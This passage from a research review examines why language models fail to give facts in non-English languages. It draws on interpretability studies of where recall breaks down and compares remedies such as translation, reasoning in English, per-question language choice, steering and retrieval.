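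In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) estimated which layers correspond to these stages in LLaMA-2-7B and in BLOOM-560M, a much smaller model with more balanced training data. They compared the internal states for an English question with those for a question in another language. The two questions asked for the same fact, the same kind of fact about different countries (such as the capitals of Canada and Spain), or unrelated facts.

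In both models, the states for unrelated questions diverged at about layer 9, which suggests that the models had by then begun to process what each question asked for. In LLaMA-2, the states for different capitals diverged from layer 12 as the answers began to differ, while the states for the same fact stayed alike across languages until layer 28. In BLOOM, which has 24 layers, these two changes came at layers 15 and 19. Every question ended with "The answer is:" in its own language, and in LLaMA-2 the final colon is often the same token across languages. The shared colon therefore accounts for some of the early similarity, but it cannot explain why different questions diverged at different layers.

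### Right in the middle, wrong at the end

Wang and colleagues then studied facts that a model gave correctly in English but wrongly in another language. They took these from their test, KLAR, which contains 2,619 facts in 17 languages, of which LLaMA-2 supports 12 and BLOOM 7. They used the logit lens to follow three candidates through the layers: the correct answer in the query language, its English equivalent, and the wrong answer that the model eventually gave.

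When the model answered wrongly, the correct answer still rose, on average, towards the top of the ranking in the middle layers, much as it did when the model answered correctly. The wrong answer overtook it only in the last layers. For example, LLaMA-2 answered The Hague instead of Amsterdam when asked in Spanish for the capital of the Netherlands, and Berlin instead of Bonn when asked in Chinese for the capital of West Germany. In cases like these, the correct English name often ranked first before the model switched to the query language.

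Wang and colleagues conclude that the switch is where the answer goes wrong. If they are right, bypassing the last layers should help. They fitted a linear function that predicts the final state from an earlier one:

*h*<sub>final</sub> ≈ *W* *h*<sub>*n*</sub> + *b*

Here *W* is a table of numbers and *b* is a list of numbers. The researchers estimated both separately for each language, using up to 25 correctly answered questions of each kind. The shortcut started from layer 30 in LLaMA-2 and layer 21 in BLOOM. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in LLaMA-2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM. The overlap between the facts a model got right in different languages also grew, by 5 points in LLaMA-2 and 6 in BLOOM.

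The published scores for each language make this weaker evidence for a faulty switch, because English improved as well.

| Model and query language | Without shortcut | With shortcut | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaMA-2-7B, English | 81.41% | 85.06% | 3.65 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, average of 11 other languages | 70.57% | 75.26% | 4.69 |
| BLOOM-560M, English | 46.81% | 58.24% | 11.43 |
| BLOOM-560M, average of 6 other languages | 42.65% | 50.58% | 7.93 |

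LLaMA-2 should need little or no change of language to answer an English question, yet the shortcut helped in English almost as much as in the other languages. In BLOOM it helped more in English, which widened the gap between English and the rest. The last layers evidently cause errors unrelated to switching languages. But LLaMA-2 gained about 7.5 points in Chinese and Japanese, twice as much as in English, so some of the improvement may be specific to those languages.

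The shortcut also skips only part of the switch, which begins at about layer 28 in LLaMA-2, while the shortcut takes over at layer 30. Wang and colleagues chose the starting layer and a scaling factor by searching for the highest accuracy, then scored the result on all of KLAR, which may have inflated the gains a little.

### How many answers go wrong earlier?

Wang and colleagues chose facts that the model knew in English, which made late failures easier to find. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, started from all the wrong answers instead. They tested Llama-3.2-3B on 2,862 facts in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish, and it answered 21.3% of the questions correctly. In 21.7% of the failures, the logit lens showed the right English answer at around layer 21, but the model then failed to convert it into the query language. In the other 78.3%, the right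 answer never ranked first in English or in the query language.

The first group supports the idea of a faulty switch. Llama could translate 56.1% of the answer words when asked directly, so it often had the necessary vocabulary. Lu and colleagues calculated the average difference between its states during translation and during factual recall, then added this difference to the state at layer 21. Among questions where the model had found the English answer, this raised the share it finished correctly from 39.6% to 67.7%. This gain is more specific than the one from Wang and colleagues' shortcut, because it counts only questions where the right English answer had already appeared.

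The larger group suggests an earlier problem. When a question asks about a country's religion, the word "religion" often becomes the top token at the end of the question shortly before the answer appears. At layer 16, this kind of topic word was Llama's top token for 43.3% of English questions but only 32.7% of those in other languages, so the model may more often fail to identify what a non-English question asks for.

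However, the 78.3% includes facts that the model may not know in any language, and probably some answers that the lens missed. When Wang and colleagues read LLaMA-2's top token at layer 30 for English questions, it was right only 43% of the time, compared with 81% for the model's final answers. Names that take more than one token may account for some of that difference. Even so, failures before the switch look common, as they did in the Nigerian study, where allowing models to answer Yorùbá questions in English closed only about a fifth of the gap.

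### When the model lacks the word

The switch seems to matter more when the output language has little training text. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (Bafna, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested Aya-23-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on translating 400 words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages. This task requires only the meaning of each word and its equivalent in the other language, not factual knowledge.

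They counted the meaning as found if a middle layer gave the right word in any language except the source. The share of failures due to translation is then

(words right at some middle layer − words right at the end) / words wrong at the end

If a model finds the meaning of 80 words out of 100 but translates only 40 correctly, the share of failed translations where it had found the meaning is (80 − 40)/60, or 67%. This share was above half for 65% of the language pairs in Aya and 78% in Llama. It was 91.1% for Llama's translations from Spanish into Marathi, an Indian language that, like Hindi, uses Devanagari. With Hindi as the source, the share averaged 59.6% in Aya and 58.2% in Llama across all the output languages.

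These percentages are probably somewhat high, because a model counted as having found the meaning if it produced a correct word in any one of dozens of languages, at any one of several layers. The order of events is better supported, since more than 90% of the words that the models eventually translated correctly had appeared earlier in some other language. Only 48.5% of the correct middle-layer words in Llama and 30.7% in Aya were in English, so the shared form is not simply English.

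The source language can also cause failures. For Telugu words, translation accounted for only 17.5% of Aya's failures, since the model usually didn't find the meaning. The output language also affected whether Aya found the meaning. When the source language was Spanish, Aya found the right meaning 33 points more often with English as the output language than with Amharic. Understanding, retrieval and translation therefore overlap more than the three-stage account implies.

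Hindi was a source language in this experiment and the instructions were always in English, so the results only partly apply to a question asked and answered in Hindi. A model could also have learned "असम", the Hindi name for Assam, and still have trouble with the everyday verbs in Bafna and colleagues' list.

### Shared circuits in larger models

Larger models appear to do better at the last stage. Bafna and colleagues repeated their test on four language pairs with Llama-3.1-70B. The larger model reached the right meaning about as often as the 8-billion-parameter version, but produced the right word more often. Translation still caused a large share of the remaining failures.

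Researchers at Anthropic studied the company's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku by looking for features, patterns of activity that correspond to a recognisable idea. When they asked for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active and triggered a feature for largeness. The model then expressed that idea in the language of the question. Larger models had a greater share of features common to several languages.

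As well as opposites, the same research programme traced a factual question in English. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude activated features for Texas before answering Austin. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, and the answer changed to Sacramento. The intermediate step of identifying the state therefore helped to produce the answer.

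Lindsey and colleagues found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the texts they tried, and they describe the published cases as a biased sample. They traced a simplified copy of the model, then checked the main steps in the original. The two examples show that Claude can use shared concepts and retrieve a fact in steps, but they don't show how often it does either when answering a question in Hindi.

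### Stored but out of reach

Reading internal states requires access to the model, and the results depend on the method. Calderon and colleagues avoided both problems by defining storage by how a model answers when prompted with the original Wikipedia passage. They sampled eight answers to each question and counted the question as passed if more than half of the gradable answers were correct.

The strongest models had stored nearly all the facts, but even with reasoning they could not recall 11–12% of the full set. In Google's open Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% in the 1-billion-weight model to 23% in the 27-billion-weight model. As storage improved, more of the remaining errors came from recall. The share of facts that a Gemma model had stored but could not give directly reached 40%.

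A fact counted as stored if the model passed at least one of two tasks, but as known only if it passed four out of four, which widens the gap between storage and recall. Suppose a model had an 80% chance of passing any task, whether or not it saw the passage, and passing one task didn't make it more likely to pass another. It would pass at least one of two tasks 96% of the time but all four only 41% of the time. In reality, a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass the next, so the distortion is smaller. Much of the gap also remains under an easier standard. When Calderon and colleagues counted only questions in the same direction as the source, GPT-5 still failed to recall 17% of its stored facts.

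Reasoning provides another check on the method. When models trained to reason did so, they recovered at most 20% of the facts they seemed not to have stored, compared with 40–65% of the stored facts they could not give directly. If the passage test measured little more than luck, these rates should have been closer.

The test doesn't show where in the network a fact is stored, and Calderon and colleagues used no questions that crossed languages. Researchers could add some by giving a model the English passage and then asking the question in Hindi. If the model answered the Hindi question correctly with the passage but not without it, it could evidently produce the answer in Hindi, and its difficulty would be recalling the fact from the question alone.

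### One store or several?

XNationQA's high scores on questions about India but low scores on questions in Hindi have at least three possible explanations. The model may have a single store of facts and retrieve the answer but fail to express it in Hindi. It may have a single store but fail to retrieve the fact when asked in Hindi. Or it may have a separate store for each language, with most facts about India in the English one. All three predict the same scores, but researchers should find different things inside the model under each one.

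| Internal test | Shared store, weak output | Shared store, weak access from Hindi | Separate stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a fact wrong only in Hindi, does the right answer appear in the middle layers of the Hindi run? | Yes | No | No |
| For a fact right in both languages, does disabling the weights that supply it in English also spoil the Hindi answer? | Yes | Yes | No |

Lu and colleagues' results are relevant to the first test. About a fifth of their model's failures fit weak output, while the rest fit either of the other explanations or a fact that is missing altogether.

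None of the studies described here ran the second test. The nearest substitute is an experiment in which Fierro and colleagues mixed English with other languages. A request formed in an English sentence could retrieve the right answer about a country named in Spanish, which would be hard to explain if facts were stored entirely separately for each language. But the experiment covered only facts that the model already gave correctly in both languages.

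How often a fact appears in training text also doesn't show whether languages share one store of facts or have separate ones. Liu and colleagues found that frequent facts were more likely to be recalled correctly, both within each language and overall. In Russian, OLMo-7B recalled facts with more than 1,000 mentions almost perfectly. Separate stores would produce this pattern, but so would a shared one if reading a name many times in Russian helps a model connect it to what it has learned in English. The Persian removal experiment suggests that small models use both shared and separate storage, since English supplied part of the Persian answers and Persian text supplied most of the rest.

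The internal evidence for a shared store also comes largely from easy facts. More than half of KLAR's questions are about capitals, continents and official languages, facts that training text in many languages is likely to state. Apart from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the models in which researchers traced factual questions had at most 9 billion weights, and their answers were usually a single word or name. Facts about a national park in Assam or Nigeria's fertility rate are harder, because they may appear in a model's training text only in English, and the relevant names may rarely appear there in another script.

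## What brings out knowledge that a model fails to give in a language?

Some methods can correct a model's wrong answers without teaching it new facts. For example, a user can translate a Hindi question into English before asking it. If the model then answers correctly, its weights probably already held the fact, but it had failed to understand the Hindi question, retrieve the fact or express it. This test doesn't require access to the model's internal states, so it also works on commercial models.

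A remedy can also make guessing easier. A model that knows none of the answers to 100 four-option questions gets about 25 right by guessing blindly in Hindi. If it understands the options better in English and can rule out two wrong ones each time, it gets about 50 right without knowing any more answers. Many remedies also have the model reason before answering, which recovers some facts in any language. If a remedy fails, the model may still know the fact, since a different remedy might bring it out.

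### Translating the question first

In translate-first prompting, a translation program puts the question into English, the model answers in English, and the program translates the answer back. The model never handles the other language, so if it answers more accurately this way, that doesn't show whether it had trouble understanding the question, retrieving the fact or expressing the answer.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Translation All You Need?*, compared this with other methods on six tests, using two models that are now old. One test, MKQA, consists of open factual questions. The table gives the average score, which measures how much the wording of the model's answer overlaps with that of the correct answer. High-resource languages here are those that each make up more than 1% of Common Crawl's text.

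| Method | ChatGPT, high-resource | ChatGPT, low-resource | Llama-2-70B, high-resource | Llama-2-70B, low-resource |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original language | 35.1 | 36.4 | 28.9 | 10.4 |
| Original language, with reasoning | 35.5 | 35.1 | 25.3 | 9.9 |
| Original question, reasoning in English | 43.3 | 41.2 | 32.7 | 25.7 |
| Google Translate first | 42.5 | 48.3 | 38.7 | 43.1 |
| NLLB (an open translation model) first | 35.4 | 43.6 | 17.8 | 24.7 |

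Llama 2's score in low-resource languages quadrupled when Google Translate was used to translate the questions into English and the answers back. Reasoning in the original language didn't help, and lucky guesses are rare on open questions, so Llama 2 must have had many facts that it could not give in those languages. The exact scores are less reliable. With Google Translate, both models scored 4 to 6 points higher for low-resource languages than for high-resource ones, although they answered in English for both groups, so translating the answers back and matching their words must have affected the results. A weaker translator can also lower scores, as NLLB did for Llama 2 in high-resource languages.

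MKQA's questions come from English-language Google searches, which favours translation into English. Translating local questions can lower accuracy instead. Liu and colleagues also tested Qwen1.5-72B and Yi-34B, which are strong in Chinese. On the Chinese version of MKQA, translation raised Qwen's score from 36.6 to 45.7 and Yi's from 13.4 to 24.5, but it lowered both models' accuracy on Chinese school-exam questions about language and social science.

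Translation should therefore help most when a model is weak in the query language and English sources cover the fact well, as with Kaziranga's location. It is more likely to do harm when the model handles the language well and most sources for the fact are in that language. Hindi may be a partial exception. In *MultiLoKo* (2025), a test of local knowledge in 31 languages, models often answered local questions better in the original language than in English, but they did better on the Hindi questions in English, despite reasonable scores in Hindi.

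### Reasoning in English and translating back

A model can also do the translating itself. In *Left Behind*, Beibitkhan (2026) asked eight models 50 questions in English, Kazakh and Mongolian. Ten were on general facts, twenty on Kazakh or Mongolian culture, and the rest on reasoning and technical subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked every answer out of two on each of accuracy, fluency and completeness.

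The average total score was 90.7% in English, 13.8 points lower in Kazakh and 16.7 points lower in Mongolian. Without one model, Aya Expanse, which often wrote Kyrgyz when asked for Kazakh, the gaps shrink to about 6 and 8 points. The published averages imply that the other seven models scored at least 95% for fluency in Kazakh and 98% in Mongolian. They lost most of their points on accuracy and completeness, so a reader could easily mistake their wrong answers for right ones.

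Beibitkhan then told the models to translate each question into English, answer it in English and translate the answer back.

| Models | Kazakh, direct | Change | Mongolian, direct | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3.2 | 79.2% | +2.2 | 75.3% | +4.3 |
| Five models trained mainly on English | 88.2% | −1.1 | 87.3% | −0.7 |

Beibitkhan suggests that the five models already use English internally, so an explicit translation adds nothing. The models also had little room to improve, since they scored only 4 to 5 points lower than in English.

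Fifty questions are too few to support firm conclusions. The Kazakh gain for Qwen3 and DeepSeek is about 13 marks out of 600, which could come from three or four more correct answers between the two models. Each model answered each question only once per method, and another run might have produced a different result. The totals also combine factual and reasoning questions, so they do not show how many facts the models recovered.

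Diskind and colleagues applied the same three steps to far more factual questions and tested how much reasoning alone helped. The questions came from ECLeKTic, whose facts come from articles that each appear in only one Wikipedia edition, and CLIKE, whose facts have Wikipedia coverage in every language tested. The gains are in percentage points relative to a direct answer.

| Language of reasoning | CLIKE | ECLeKTic |
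|---|---:|---:|
| Same as the question | +7 | +6 |
| English | +12 | +9 |
| Chosen by the model after considering the fact's origin | +16 | +15 |

Reasoning in the language of the question produced over half the gain that reasoning in English did, but the additional gain from English was much larger in some languages than in others. On CLIKE questions in Japanese, accuracy was 39.3% for direct answers, 52.6% with reasoning in Japanese and 67.2% with reasoning in English, which is about the same as for direct answers to English questions. In Hindi, the three figures were 65.1%, 63.5% and 70.4%, but the standard errors were more than 3 points, so the differences could be due to chance.

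### Reaching local facts from an English question

The opposite problem arises when someone asks in English about a fact that the model learned in Korean. In *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual* (later retitled *When Language Shapes Thought*), Kang and Kim (2025) tested whether an instruction could help. They translated 3,871 multiple-choice questions from Chinese, Korean and Arabic tests into English, and told four models to think in each question's original language but answer in English.

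Accuracy rose in all twelve combinations of model and language, but only by 0.1 to 3.2 points. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite scored 78.1% on the Korean questions when they were asked in Korean and 67.6% when they were asked in English. Telling it to think in Korean raised the English score to 69.3%, closing about a sixth of the gap.

Kang and Kim conclude that a model retrieves facts better when its "thought" is in the language of those facts. But the models nearly always wrote their whole response in English, so there is little evidence that they were thinking in another language. The instruction may instead have indicated which country's facts were relevant. The exception was Gemini on the Chinese questions, which wrote in English only 28% of the time and also had the largest gain in accuracy.

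When the researchers left the questions in the original language and told the models to think in English, accuracy fell in all twelve cases, by 0.2 to 2.8 points. This is consistent with Diskind and colleagues' result, because most of their ECLeKTic questions were already in a different language from the one in which the model had learned the fact, such as a Japanese question about a Hindi article. Switching those questions to English therefore didn't replace the language in which the model had learned the fact.

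### Choosing a language for each question

No single language is best for drawing out all of a model's facts. Romanou and colleagues looked at regional questions that a model answered correctly in either the original language or English, but not both. Frontier models got the answer right in the original language in 61–73% of these cases. They got it right in English in the other 27–39%, even though they did better in the original language overall.

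Agarwal, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür (2025), in *Language Specific Knowledge*, tried to learn the best language for each topic in four steps:

1. They grouped several thousand practice questions by meaning.
2. They had the model answer each one while reasoning in each of 16 languages.
3. They gave each group the language with the highest accuracy.
4. They matched each new question to the nearest group, translated it into that group's language and had the model reason in it.

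They tested nine open models with up to 14 billion weights. On CultureAtlas, which asks models to pick the true statement about a country from four, this method scored 10.4% higher in relative terms than the best alternative, equivalent to a rise from 50% to about 55%. On questions from BLEnD, the test of everyday life, it beat using English by 23.6% on average but did only about as well as using one well-chosen language throughout. The English scores there may be too low, since Gemma 3-12B got only 24%, about the same as guessing.

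The chosen languages often had no connection with the country. For a group of questions about Chinese customs, the best language was Italian, Portuguese, Russian or Chinese, depending on the model. A model probably did not learn Chinese customs mainly from Portuguese text. Several languages often tied or nearly tied, and some may have helped by changing how the model handled the options. The test is also a poor measure of factual recall. In the sample question about Samoa, the correct answer is only that Samoan culture has several possible group structures.

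When Agarwal and colleagues let models choose a language, most usually picked English and did about as well as when they used only English. Diskind and colleagues had more success by telling models to consider first where a fact came from. This gave 53.1% accuracy on ECLeKTic, slightly more than the 51.0% when they told the model the source article's language. The model apparently knew enough about the subject to choose a useful language, even when it could not answer directly.

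### Steering the internal state

Researchers can change an open-weight model's internal calculations instead of changing the question. Steering means adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal state as it answers. In *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, Manev (2026) used steering to make Gemma 3-12B answer English questions as it would answer them in German, Spanish or Bulgarian.

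Many of the questions had more than one valid answer. The chess champion Boris Spassky, for example, held more than one citizenship, and a model may favour a different one in each language. Manev used a method called contrastive activation addition:

1. Ask the same question repeatedly in English and, say, German, and find an answer that the model prefers in each language.
2. Put both answers in an English multiple-choice question. Run the model once with the German-preferred answer and once with the English-preferred one, and record the state at a chosen layer each time.
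3. Subtract the second state from the first, and average the differences over many questions to get the steering vector *v*.
4. While the model answers a new English question, replace the state *h* at that layer with *h* + *mv*, where *m* sets the strength.

Manev measured how much the English answers differed from those in the target language, on a scale from 0 (the same answers equally often) to 1 (no answers in common). The table gives the results for the most reliable of three ways of pairing answers, with about 25 test subjects per language. It also includes a simpler remedy, telling the model to answer from the perspective of a typical person in the target country.

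| | Bulgarian | German | Spanish |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No change | 0.583 | 0.524 | 0.466 |
| Steering | 0.504 | 0.436 | 0.436 |
| Instruction | 0.490 | 0.396 | 0.411 |

The instruction worked better than steering in all three languages and had fewer side effects. In one setting, the Bulgarian vector made the answers worse for 182 ordinary facts and better for only 36. Steering also required a search over 48 layers and 15 strengths, and the best combination differed by language.

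Manev concludes that inconsistency between languages is partly "a selection problem", because the model already has the other answer and needs only a push to choose it. The results fit this conclusion, but they measure a change in preference, not accuracy. If both answers are valid, the model had not failed to give a fact.

Lu and colleagues came closer to correcting real failures. Their vector helped Llama-3.2-3B finish answers it had already found in English, and they built a second vector for failures at the earlier recall stage. Wang and colleagues' shortcut past the last layers also raised factual accuracy. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), steering added 4.9 points on school mathematics, and in one model it worked about as well as having the model translate the question first. Steering and translation may partly correct the same weakness, but mathematics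 does not test whether steering can bring out a fact.

### When the fact was never learned

No prompt or steering vector can recover a fact that the model never learned. Missing knowledge is the most likely explanation for many of the questions that Romanou and colleagues' models missed in both languages, and for most of the Nigerian statistics. Such facts have to come from new training text or from a document supplied with the question.

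In *BertaQA*, further training on Basque text improved a model's answers to local questions in both Basque and English, though more in Basque. In other studies, models adapted to a single language have shown less consistent gains in local knowledge.

Kang and Kim trained Llama-3.1-70B further on 100,000 Korean statements about Korean culture. Accuracy on their Korean test questions hardly changed in either English or Korean. Training on English translations of the statements instead raised accuracy from 62.8% to 64.6% in English but lowered it from 65.5% to 64.3% in Korean. Adding "Let's think in Korean" to the original Korean statements raised the English score almost as much, to 64.5%, without lowering the Korean score. Each of these changes amounts to at most about 25 of 1,345 questions. They also did not choose statements that contained the answers, so the experiment is weak evidence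 of how well training can supply a particular missing fact.

Documents can supply a fact without any training, but only if the system finds the right document. Models gained far more from having the source passage on ECLeKTic than from web search on MSQA's local questions.

The gains in the next table come from different models and tests, so they do not rank the remedies.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Measured gain |
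|---|---|---|
| Translate the question into English first | Weakness in the query language at any stage | 12 points for ChatGPT and 33 for Llama 2 on MKQA in low-resource languages; a loss on Chinese exams for two models strong in Chinese |
| Reason in English and translate back | The same, if the model can translate | 9 points on ECLeKTic; 2 to 4 for two models in Kazakh and Mongolian, and a loss of about 1 for five others |
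| Ask in English but think in the local language | Local facts that are hard to reach from English | 0.1 to 3.2 points |
| Choose a language for each question | Facts that are easier to reach in different languages | 15 points on ECLeKTic; 10.4% (relative) on CultureAtlas |
| Steer the internal state | A preference for the answer favoured in English | Answers closer to the target language's; accuracy not the main measure |
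| Train on new text | A missing fact | Up to 1.8 points in English after training on Korean culture |
| Supply documents | A missing fact, or one the model cannot recall | About 5 points on MSQA with web search; about 60 on ECLeKTic with the source passage |
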